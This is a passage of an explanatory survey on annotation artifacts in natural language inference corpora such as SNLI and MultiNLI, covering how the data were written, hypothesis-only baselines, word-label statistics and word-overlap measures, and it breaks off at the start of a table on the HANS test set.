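# Annotation artifacts in natural language inference corpora, and how they depend on who writes the examples and how

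## What natural language inference is and how its corpora are written

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one short text, the premise, implies about the truth of another, the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must then be true, so its label is entailment. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, because the dogs can't run and sit at once, so its label is contradiction. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true, because the premise gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running, so its label is neutral. These examples come from the writers' instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

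The labels rest on ordinary reading and do not require logical proof. *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) defines the task by what a reasonable person would infer from the premise. Contradiction is hard to label this way because it depends on whether both sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. If annotators never assume a shared event, they will find almost no contradictions except among sweeping universal claims. If they always assume one, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about what someone had for lunch. Corpus builders have to decide which assumption annotators should make before the writing starts.

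### The early test sets

Specialists wrote the first collections, which were small. The FraCaS consortium, a research project of the mid-1990s, published 346 problems in 1996, grouped by the aspect of meaning each one tests, such as quantifiers, plurals, comparatives or tense. In one problem, the premise is "No delegate finished the report on time" and the question is whether no delegate finished the report. The answer is "don't know", since someone may have finished late. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney later turned the original questions into declarative hypotheses and counted 180 answers of "yes", 94 of "don't know" and only 31 of "no". The remaining answers were too qualified to sort simply.

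The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. Annotators built pairs of texts and hypotheses from material used in language applications. For question answering, an annotator took a question and a passage returned by a search system, picked an answer from the passage, and combined the question and answer into a statement, which became the hypothesis. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), a second judge agreed with the pair's creator on roughly 80% of examples, a kappa of 0.6 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce). The organisers discarded the disputed pairs and another 13% that looked controversial, which left 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs. The organisers counted very probable inferences as entailments. For example, a text about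 a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal entails that the cardinal died in 1993, even though he could in theory have survived into 1994.

The procedure was stricter by the third round. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) had three annotators judge each of 1,600 pairs. Agreement on the test set rose to 87.8%, with a kappa of 0.75, but the organisers still removed 19.2% of the pairs because annotators disagreed. The main task had only two labels, entailment and no entailment. In a pilot task, systems also had to separate hypotheses that the text contradicts from those it neither entails nor contradicts. SNLI later used the same three-way division.

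### How SNLI came to be written

Neural networks need far more than a thousand examples, and SNLI supplied 570,152. The method behind that number matters for everything that follows.

The corpus starts from photo captions in Flickr30k, an earlier crowdsourced collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 images. Most of the captions are plain descriptions of a scene. Crowd writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform where people do small tasks for pay, saw each caption without its photo. They then wrote three new captions, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. An FAQ page warned against shortcuts such as reusing one sentence for many captions, but the researchers set no minimum length and accepted bare noun phrases. About 2,500 people contributed.

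The captions solve the boat problem fairly well. Premise and hypothesis both describe one photo, so a writer who reads about a dog can assume that there is one dog and contradict the caption by having it do something else. Each caption also comes with three boxes, one for each label, which guarantees equal numbers of each. But the writer is given the label first, such as "definitely false", and has to invent a sentence to fit it. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) call corpora made this way "elicited". They contrast them with "judged" corpora, where a program pairs up the sentences and people only supply labels, and with "recast" corpora, which a program converts from data for another language task.

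The researchers then asked four other workers to label each pair in a subset of some 57,000, about a tenth of the total. An early batch contained random guessing, so they deleted it and restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers. Including the writer's own label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the gold label, the one that counts as correct. Around 2% of the pairs had no majority. These remain in the distributed files, but the researchers left them out of their own training and evaluation. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 overall and lowest for neutral, at 0.60.

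All 20,000 development and test pairs went through this check, but only about 37,000 of the 550,152 training pairs did. The other 93% or so have only the label the writer was asked to write for. On the validated pairs, the majority confirmed the writer's label 91.2% of the time. If the unchecked pairs are similar, a majority vote would fail to confirm about one training label in eleven.

### What MultiNLI changed

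Captions describe visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or obligation. To address this, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI). Its premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. The training data covers five of the genres. The development and test data cover all ten, with a "matched" half from the training genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five. The researchers wrote five versions of the instructions to suit different genres and hired 387 workers through a different platform, Hybrid.

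| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of premises | photo captions | ten genres |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean premise length (tokens) | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Validated pairs with all five votes the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual votes that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label matches the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
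| No majority for any label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

People agreed about as well on MultiNLI's varied texts as on SNLI's captions, but models did worse on the varied texts. ESIM, then one of the best NLI models, scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI, but only 72.3% on matched MultiNLI and 72.1% on mismatched after training on MultiNLI. The small gap between the matched and mismatched scores is limited evidence that ESIM can handle new genres, because only the source text in the mismatched genres is new. The same group of workers wrote the hypotheses for all ten genres, and they were always asked for one sentence that is definitely correct, one that might be, and one that is definitely incorrect.

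### What the corpora are for

*The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, the Stanford NLP Group's page for distributing the data, describes SNLI as both a benchmark for comparing systems and a resource for building them.

NLI corpora were most prominent as benchmarks before large language models. MultiNLI was part of GLUE, a widely used suite of language-understanding tests, and RTE data went into both GLUE and its successor, SuperGLUE. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that among the papers announcing major large language models, only GPT-3's had reported an NLI score, though the tests still separated large models from small ones. They also read 40 of the MultiNLI items that the biggest model in their study got "wrong", and all 40 could be read in more than one way. Researchers still use the format. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language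 Inference* (2026) uses SNLI among its test sets for language models, and *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a new corpus about Southeast Asian cultures.

Researchers now often use the corpora to train classifiers that detect a language model's fabrications. The evidence is the premise and the model's claim is the hypothesis; if the evidence doesn't entail the claim, the claim is suspect. *HalluScan* (2026) does this with a classifier trained on MultiNLI, while *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a larger one trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and four other datasets.

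NLI corpora are also used less directly, for intermediate training, which Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) described in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*. A model first learns from unlabelled text, then trains on a task with plenty of labelled examples, such as MultiNLI, and finally trains on the target task, which may have few. They tried this on BERT, Google's language model of that year. On the RTE task in GLUE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, adding the MultiNLI step raised BERT's development-set accuracy from 70.0% to 83.4%. The same step lowered the score on a test of grammatical acceptability from 62.1 to 59.8, so the benefit depends on the target task. The technique was still in use in 2025, when *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* started three of its GLUE tasks from a model already trained on MultiNLI and described this as standard practice.

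### Cues and annotation artifacts

A crowd writer produced three hypotheses for the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailment is "There are at least three people on a loading dock." In the neutral one, the woman sells bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family," and in the contradiction, she "is not taking money for any of her sticks." A reader who has never seen the premise can make a good guess at the labels. "At least three people" is vague and safe, as a sentence would be if it had to be true. The family is the kind of detail that people add when they want something plausible but unconfirmed, and "not" looks like a denial of whatever the premise said.

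The example comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), which showed that a simple text classifier could also guess labels from the hypothesis alone across the whole SNLI corpus. It was right 67% of the time, while always guessing the most common label gets 34%. This is a problem because the task is supposed to be about the relation between two sentences, and, as Poliak and colleagues argue, interesting inference should depend on both.

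A cue is a feature of an example that predicts its label without any inference, such as a word like "not", a turn of phrase, or the length of the sentence. An annotation artifact is a cue introduced by the way people wrote or labelled the examples. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the framing of the writing task leads crowd writers to fall into a few habits, and that these habits produce the artifacts.

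Artifacts can arise even when every example is labeled correctly, because the problem is in how the examples are distributed. There is nothing wrong with any of the loading-dock pairs. The woman is selling sticks, so it is false that she takes no money for them, and "contradiction" is the correct label. Imagine a corpus with equal numbers of each label in which 300 hypotheses contain the word "nobody". If 100 of them are entailments, 100 neutral and 100 contradictions, the word doesn't help predict the label. If 280 are contradictions, guessing "contradiction" whenever the word appears is right 93% of the time, even though all 300 labels may be correct.

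Relabelling can't catch an artifact, because the validators judge whether each label fits its pair, and a contradiction with "not" in it passes easily. A corpus can therefore have high agreement figures and still be full of cues. Finding them requires counting across many examples. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, tagged 100 SNLI test pairs by hand to see what kinds of sentences the corpus contained. Nine hypotheses added a modifier or a prepositional phrase to the premise's wording, and eight of the nine were neutral. All three of the form "there is X" were entailments. These numbers are tiny, but they show a skew two years before anyone published a systematic test for it.

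Specialists have this problem too. The organisers of the first RTE challenge told their annotators to avoid a strong link between entailment and shared words. The annotators seem to have overcorrected, because among pairs whose two texts shared very many words, non-entailments outnumbered entailments. Some competing teams noticed this, and it affected the design or performance of their systems.

### Testing and training

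How much an artifact matters depends on what the corpus is for. In a test, it clearly makes scores less reliable. A model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "not" appears will get some examples right without making the inference, and nobody can tell from the score alone how many.

Training data are judged by a different standard: whether a model that learns from them gets better at something else. Cues might hurt there too, since a model could learn the cue and little else, but that is a guess that needs its own evidence. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues tested it by having professional annotators write five training sets of 8,500 examples each, one under MultiNLI's protocol and four under altered protocols. All four alterations weakened the association between particular words and particular labels. Yet the original protocol, which produced the strongest associations, reliably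 gave the best results when the researchers used the data for intermediate training.

Training and testing also compete for money. The same researchers skipped relabelling and designated no test set, because they preferred to spend their annotators' hours on more examples. That is defensible for training, since a model can tolerate a fair number of wrong labels, but it would be a poor choice for a test, where each wrong label marks a correct answer as an error. Annotators were paid to give four extra labels to every pair in the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets.

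## Testing whether the hypothesis alone gives away the label

The hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" is an entailment after the premise "Two boys are swimming in the pool", a contradiction after "Two women are swimming in the pool", and neutral after "Two girls are playing basketball" (Tsuchiya, 2018, *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*). Because the label depends on the premise, a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. The standard test for cues is to train such a classifier and check whether it does better, which would mean that something in the hypotheses reveals the labels.

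*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The tester removes the premise from every example in the training and test data, trains a classifier from scratch on the hypotheses and their labels, and measures its accuracy on the test hypotheses. The tester then compares that accuracy with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always answering with the most frequent label. If the classifier clearly beats the baseline, the hypotheses contain cues to the label, and the next step is to find the words responsible.

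The test needs a separate classifier trained only on hypotheses. If a model trained on whole pairs is tested on hypotheses without premises, its score depends partly on how it handles input unlike its training data, which has little to do with the corpus.

### The first results

Three groups published this test in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It reached 67% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results, so the finding wasn't specific to fastText.

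Tsuchiya used something even simpler, a Naive Bayes classifier, which picks a label by combining how often each word in the hypothesis occurs under each label. It got 63.3% on SNLI. A lead that large over the baseline has a probability of about 10 to the power of −202 of arising by chance. (Readers who look up the paper should know that its "null hypothesis" is the reverse of the usual one. It states that the labels *are* predictable without the premise, so a corpus with cues is one where the test fails to reject it.)

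Tsuchiya ran the same classifier on SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a smaller corpus that also starts from Flickr30k captions. The classifier scored 56.7%, exactly the baseline. Tsuchiya suggested that this might be because the SICK sentences come from hand-written rules for altering captions, whereas people composed the SNLI hypotheses. That is possible, but the score is weak evidence that SICK hypotheses don't give away the label, because the classifier seems to have learned very little. It had only 4,500 SICK examples to learn from, more than half of them neutral, and it answered "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test hypotheses.

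### Ten corpora compared

Poliak and colleagues ran the widest of the early surveys. They modified InferSent, a neural network that was competitive on SNLI at the time, to read only the hypothesis. They trained and tested it separately on ten corpora, of which two were elicited, five judged and three recast. The figures below are accuracies on the test set, or on the matched development set for MultiNLI.

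| Corpus | Type | Where the hypotheses come from | Examples | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | crowd writers | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | elicited | crowd writers | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| JOCI | judged | automatic generation | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | judged | science questions and answers | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | judged | captions altered by rule | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
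| MPE | judged | simplified captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | judged | premises with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | recast | templates about participants in an event | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | premises with a word replaced | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | recast | premises with a pronoun filled in | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. On SPR, it also beat the best published result from models given both sentences (80.6%).

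The model improved most over the baseline on SNLI, where it doubled the baseline's accuracy. Poliak and colleagues found no clear trend by corpus type, however, and don't conclude that asking people to write hypotheses is what creates cues. Two judged corpora and two recast ones also had cues, though nobody was asked to write hypotheses for them. The model's accuracy also differed by more than 13 points between SNLI and MultiNLI, which used nearly the same writing task.

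The different baselines also make the types hard to compare. SNLI's labels are balanced, so a classifier starts from 34% and has a lot of room to improve, whereas ADD-1 starts from 85%. One way to adjust for this is to measure the share of the baseline's errors that the classifier removes. This changes the ranking: SPR is worst at 61%, followed by SNLI at 53% and MultiNLI at 31%.

Corpus size is another confounder. The four corpora on which the model only matched the baseline are also the four smallest, with 10,000 examples or fewer. The survey can't show whether these corpora contain fewer cues or the network had too little data to learn them.

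Where there is a lead, it can have different causes. In FN+, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements produced hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses. Among those the model had labelled correctly, 88% of the 50 entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 that were not entailed. The model seems to have been using bad grammar as a cue. In SPR, many hypotheses state that some participant in an event was sentient, and a model can learn that experts are sentient and campaigns aren't. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge about the world is not strictly wrong, but an example that can be labelled this way doesn't test inference from the premise.

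### Finding the words responsible

A classifier's accuracy shows that there are cues but not what they are. The simplest way to find them is to count how often each word goes with each label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Bowman and colleagues analysed a random sample of 8,500 MultiNLI training examples. The word "no" occurs 461 times in the hypotheses, and 407 of those hypotheses are contradictions, so p(contradiction | no) is 0.883. If the word were unrelated to the label, the figure would be about a third.

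Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses the same thing as a ratio. It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln( p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) )

This simplifies to ln( p(label | word) / p(label) ). With three balanced labels, the PMI for "no" is ln(0.883/0.333), or about 0.97, and the highest possible value is ln 3, about 1.10, for a word that occurs under only one label. A PMI of zero means no association.

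A word that occurs only once in the corpus has a p(label | word) of 1 for the label it appears under, and so has the maximum PMI, though it is useless as a cue. Smoothing corrects this by adding a fixed number to each word's count under each label. Gururangan and colleagues added 100, which reduces the PMI of a word seen once to less than 0.01 but hardly changes the PMI of a word seen many thousands of times.

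Bowman and colleagues report a smoothed PMI of 0.931 for "no". They followed the method of Gururangan and colleagues, which adds 100 to each count, but that would give about 0.69. The reported value is consistent with adding 10, since ln(3 × 417/491) is 0.935. PMI values from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same smoothing on samples of similar size.

The four words with the highest smoothed PMI in the sample show the effect of smoothing. The last column measures statistical significance, as explained below.

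| Word | In contradictions / in all hypotheses | p(contradiction given word) | PMI, unsmoothed | PMI, as published | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 407 / 461 | 0.883 | 0.97 | 0.931 | 25.0 |
| any | 169 / 208 | 0.813 | 0.89 | 0.809 | 14.7 |
| never | 75 / 90 | 0.833 | 0.92 | 0.749 | 10.1 |
| nothing | 43 / 47 | 0.915 | 1.01 | 0.721 | 8.5 |

Without smoothing, "nothing" comes first. With it, "nothing" drops to last, because 47 occurrences are much weaker evidence than 461.

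Other methods balance the strength of a word's association with a label against the word's frequency. Poliak and colleagues dropped words that occurred fewer than five times and sorted the most strongly associated of the rest by frequency, since a common word affects more examples. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) similarly lists words with a p(label | word) of at least 0.8 in order of frequency. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) instead multiplies PMI by the logarithm of the number of times the word and label occur together. An older method, which multiplies by the raw frequency, put "in the" at the top of the list for contradictions in SNLI, though only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions. With the logarithm, "nobody is" came first.

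A list of words doesn't explain the whole score, though. Proebsting and Poliak trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only the ten most informative words in SNLI, and it barely beat the baseline. SNLI's cues are spread thinly over a large vocabulary, and some involve several words. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed between them. One such pattern is "A", two arbitrary words, then "outdoors" and a full stop, and 96% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain it are entailments. A classifier that used only single telltale words reached 60.2% on SNLI, one that used the longer patterns reached 64.4%, and fastText reached 67.2%. Deleting the top twenty words from a corpus would probably leave most of the problem in place.

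### A significance test for single words

PMI has no natural cut-off, so analysts have to choose one. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test instead. They make the strong assumption that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. A competent reader knows that "amazing", though common in favourable film reviews, can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and so reads the rest before deciding. They call tasks that meet this assumption competency problems. In a three-label corpus, each word should then occur under each label a third of the time, apart from random variation.

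The test measures how far a word departs from that:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed p(label | word), p₀ is the expected share of 1/3, and n is the number of times the word occurs. For "no", the numerator is 0.883 − 0.333, or about 0.55, and the denominator is the square root of 0.222/461, or about 0.022. z is therefore about 25, so the observed share is about 25 standard deviations above the share expected by chance.

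SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag around 280 of them. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, a standard precaution called the Bonferroni correction, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. The test then flags a word that occurs 100 times if at least about 57% of those occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough.

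So the test picks up many common words with a slight skew, which a PMI ranking would miss. In SNLI, the two words most strongly tied to neutral by this measure are "for" and "to". Such weak associations may still matter. When Gardner and colleagues gave an SNLI-trained model single-word inputs, the words with the highest z raised the probability of the associated label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the words with the lowest z. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so this is only a rough indication of what the model does with real sentences.

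They also explain why these skews are so hard to avoid. In a task with two labels, a writer might think of examples containing some word, half of them with each label. The writer keeps every example with label A but discards those with label B with probability r, because they feel slightly off. The share of kept examples with label A is then 1/(2 − r), or 56% when r is 0.2. Collecting more data from the same writers doesn't change this share but reduces the random variation around it, so the test becomes increasingly likely to flag the word. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on a random 24% of SNLI, it flagged far fewer words than in the full corpus. Counts of flagged words are therefore only comparable between corpora of the same size.

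### Eisenstein's objection

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) argues that treating every word correlated with the label as an artifact conflates two things. Eisenstein supports this with a toy version of sentiment analysis in which every sentence names a food, then has "is" or "isn't", and then an adjective, as in "the pizza is delicious".

Suppose first that the reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts a positive label, but replacing it with "sushi" in any given sentence wouldn't change the sentiment. A model that relies on "pizza" will fail on reviews by people with other tastes. People usually mean this kind of correlation when they call one spurious.

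"Delicious" is different, because it can predict the label even when writers are neither careless nor biased, just because people don't negate very often. If there are 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, and writers use "isn't" in 10% of each, then 90 of the positive sentences contain a favourable adjective ("is delicious") and 10 an unfavourable one ("isn't disappointing"), while the negative sentences show the reverse. A favourable adjective therefore predicts a positive label 90% of the time. For neither the verb nor the adjective to carry any information, writers would have to use "isn't" in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. Real language has far more kinds of construction, and each adds another balance that has to hold. Even with perfect balance, changing the adjective would still flip a sentence's sentiment, so the absence of a correlation doesn't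 show that a word is irrelevant to the label.

Eisenstein concludes that a correlation between a word and a label is necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Deciding which correlations are harmful takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) goes further and argues that in language tasks, most of the correlated features people worry about do bear on the label, as "delicious" does.

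The objection applies to negation, the best-known cue in NLI. Adding "not" to a hypothesis often changes its label, so "not" is relevant in a way that "pizza" isn't, and Eisenstein acknowledges that neither criterion singles out negation as the problem. But we don't have to fall back on intuition. The builder of an elicited corpus decides how many hypotheses of each label there are and can influence how people write them, so there is no natural rate of negation to preserve. The assumption of Gardner and colleagues is therefore a sensible target for a test set, even if it describes language poorly. The flagged words are best treated as candidates for someone to check in context.

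### Why scores are hard to compare

Hypothesis-only accuracy looks like a property of a corpus, but it also depends on the classifier. Nguyen (2023), in *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation*, used ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained language model, and so did Román Jaimes. These and other studies give the following scores for SNLI, with small differences in which held-out examples they used:

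| Hypothesis-only classifier | Study | Accuracy on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on telltale single words | Liu and colleagues | 60.2% |
| ELECTRA-small | Román Jaimes | 61.6% |
| Naive Bayes | Tsuchiya | 63.3% |
| fastText | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% |
| InferSent | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% |
| ELECTRA-small | Nguyen | 69.4% |
| BERT | Feng and colleagues | 70.1% |
| BERT | Proebsting and Poliak | 72% |

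These results span 12 points on one corpus. The two ELECTRA-small results differ by almost 8 points, even though Román Jaimes's model did slightly better than Nguyen's when given both sentences (89.4% against 88.3%). Nguyen trained for about twice as many passes over the data and kept the best saved version, which may explain some of the gap. If one paper reports 62% for its corpus and another reports 69%, the difference could easily come from the training settings.

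The amount of training data matters just as much. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on MultiNLI hypotheses. It scored 62.0% with the full training set and 56.8% with 8,500 examples. The effect was much larger on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a corpus whose crowd writers tried to write hypotheses that would fool a model. With 8,500 training examples, RoBERTa got 34.3% on the ANLI validation set, about what guessing would give, so that experiment alone would have suggested that the hypotheses didn't give away the labels. With the full 1.1 million examples, which include SNLI and MultiNLI, it got 53.2%.

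Label balance also affects the comparison, as the ten-corpus survey showed, so accuracy is hard to interpret without its baseline. If the same people wrote the training and test sets, a classifier can also use their personal habits to predict labels. A fair comparison between two writing protocols therefore requires the same classifier and settings, equally large training sets, the same mix of labels, and the same degree of overlap between training and test writers.

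Some researchers want to use the hypothesis-only score as the baseline that NLI models have to beat. Román Jaimes, following Poliak and colleagues, argues that accuracy below it probably comes from cues and not from inference. This is a reasonable way to judge a test, but it doesn't show how a particular model gets its answers. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) argues that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning sign about the corpus, not proof that models given the premise ignore it.

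### Why a low score does not certify a corpus

A hypothesis-only classifier can only find cues that lie entirely in the hypothesis. Feng and colleagues built corpora to show how much such a classifier can miss. For the first, they made three copies of each SNLI example, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with that copy's label. A hypothesis-only classifier gets the same sentence with three different labels, so its accuracy can't exceed a third, while a model that also gets the premise can take the label directly from it.

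A premise-only classifier would catch that trick, so they made a second corpus that defeats both. It uses six code words, here A to F. Each premise contains A, C or E, each hypothesis contains B, D or F, and the combination determines the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
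| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. If the text consists only of code words, any classifier that sees only the premise or only the hypothesis scores at chance. A classifier that sees both can score 100% by memorising the nine combinations, without understanding anything.

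Such a corpus would not arise by accident, but Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI. When they also gave their hypothesis-only BERT the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which removed about 15% of the errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera", which would not help a person choose the label. In the training data, though, children in captions that end in "camera" tend to be smiling, and hypotheses that say they are crying are contradictions. With the noun added, BERT labeled the example correctly.

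Recent papers still treat low hypothesis-only scores as evidence that a corpus is free of artifacts. *SEA-NLI* gave two language models only the hypotheses and reported F1 scores of 21% to 29% (F1 combines how many of a label's examples a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label). Because random guessing would score 33.3%, the paper concluded that its corpus is robust against simple artifacts. But a model that always gives the same answer gets an average F1 of about 17% on three balanced labels, so scores in the twenties may only mean that a model gave one answer most of the time. Language models do this when their input is damaged. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) removed the nouns from MultiNLI pairs, and one model, Muse Glimmer 30B, then gave the same answer at least 96% of the time.

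*A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that its data contain no hypothesis-only artifacts, on the grounds that classifiers did much worse without the premises. Those classifiers were trained on a different corpus, so they could only have picked up cues that the two corpora share. A large drop also proves little, because BERT loses 18 points on SNLI when it can't see the premises, even though SNLI is full of cues. A better test is to train a classifier on hypotheses from the same source as the test data and compare its accuracy with the majority baseline. If a corpus has no training set, its builder can split the test data, train on one part and test on the other, though the result will be weak evidence if the corpus is small.

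A corpus can also pass the test properly even though models can still beat chance without its premises. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis examined 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with passages of evidence. The passage serves as the premise and the question as the hypothesis. A classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline on the three most recent test sets. Yet large language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence, most likely because they already knew the answers. When a corpus is meant to test such models, it is worth also running the models themselves without premises.

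Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend reporting a hypothesis-only analysis alongside results on how well models perform on altered NLI data, but they add that a simple classifier like theirs will miss cues that a stronger one would find. Even a strong hypothesis-only classifier will miss cues that depend on both sentences, the best-known of which is the number of words the premise and hypothesis share.

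## Testing whether word overlap gives away the label

Word overlap depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a corpus can pass the hypothesis-only test even if its entailed hypotheses reuse words from their premises and its other hypotheses don't. For example, every word of the hypothesis "A little kid in blue sledding" also occurs in its premise, "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill", and the label is entailment. If the premise were about a man cooking dinner, the same hypothesis would share almost no words with it.

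### Four measures of overlap

Studies measure overlap in different ways, and the results are not interchangeable. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) uses the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. *IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021), which introduces an Indonesian corpus, uses three other measures. The table applies all four to the premise "Anna visited Ben in Paris yesterday" and the hypothesis "Ben visited Anna in France".

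| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hypothesis words found in the premise | shared words / words in the hypothesis | 4/5 = 80% |
| New-token rate | hypothesis words missing from the premise / words in the hypothesis | 1/5 = 20% |
| Jaccard index | shared words / distinct words in the two sentences together | 4/7 = 57% |
| Longest common subsequence | longest series of words in the same order in both sentences, gaps allowed / words in the hypothesis | 2/5 = 40% |

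The new-token rate is the first measure subtracted from 100%. The Jaccard index also depends on the length of the premise. If Anna had visited Ben "with her two brothers", the index would fall to 4/11, or 36%, even though the hypothesis would copy just as many words from the premise. The index is therefore a poor choice for comparing corpora whose premises differ in length, such as SNLI and MultiNLI. Only the longest common subsequence depends on word order. Here it is low because Anna and Ben have swapped places; "Anna visited Ben in France" would score 80%.

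Smaller decisions also change the measured overlap, such as whether "visit" matches "visited" and whether words like "in" and "the" count. A published overlap figure should come with its formula and an account of these decisions.

### Hypotheses made only of premise words

Word overlap gives away the label most clearly when every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that this is true of 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of such hypotheses are entailments.

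They are rarer in MultiNLI, but the skew is similar. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted them in nearly the whole training set and found that they make up 1.6% of entailments, 0.05% of neutral pairs and 0.13% of contradictions. About 90% of them are entailments.

Even careful writers would produce some of this skew, because entailments tend to share more words with the premise than other hypotheses do. Removing words from a true sentence usually leaves another true sentence. For example, if the author read the book, then the author read. A neutral hypothesis has to add something the premise doesn't settle, which normally takes a new word. A contradiction often needs one too, such as "sitting" when the dogs in the premise are running. Eisenstein's reviewers similarly produce a link between "delicious" and praise without being careless.

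Word overlap becomes a shortcut when a model treats it as sufficient for entailment. "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" doesn't entail "The young man is giving the old man a hug", although the second sentence contains no new words. To label this pair correctly, a model has to distinguish who is doing what to whom. If the corpus has hardly any pairs like this, a model that only counts shared words will make few extra errors as a result, in training or on a test set from the same writers.

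### HANS, a test built from counterexamples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set to find out whether models had learned this shortcut. They called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), and it targets three rules of thumb:

| Heuristic | Assumption | Example where it works | Example where it fails |
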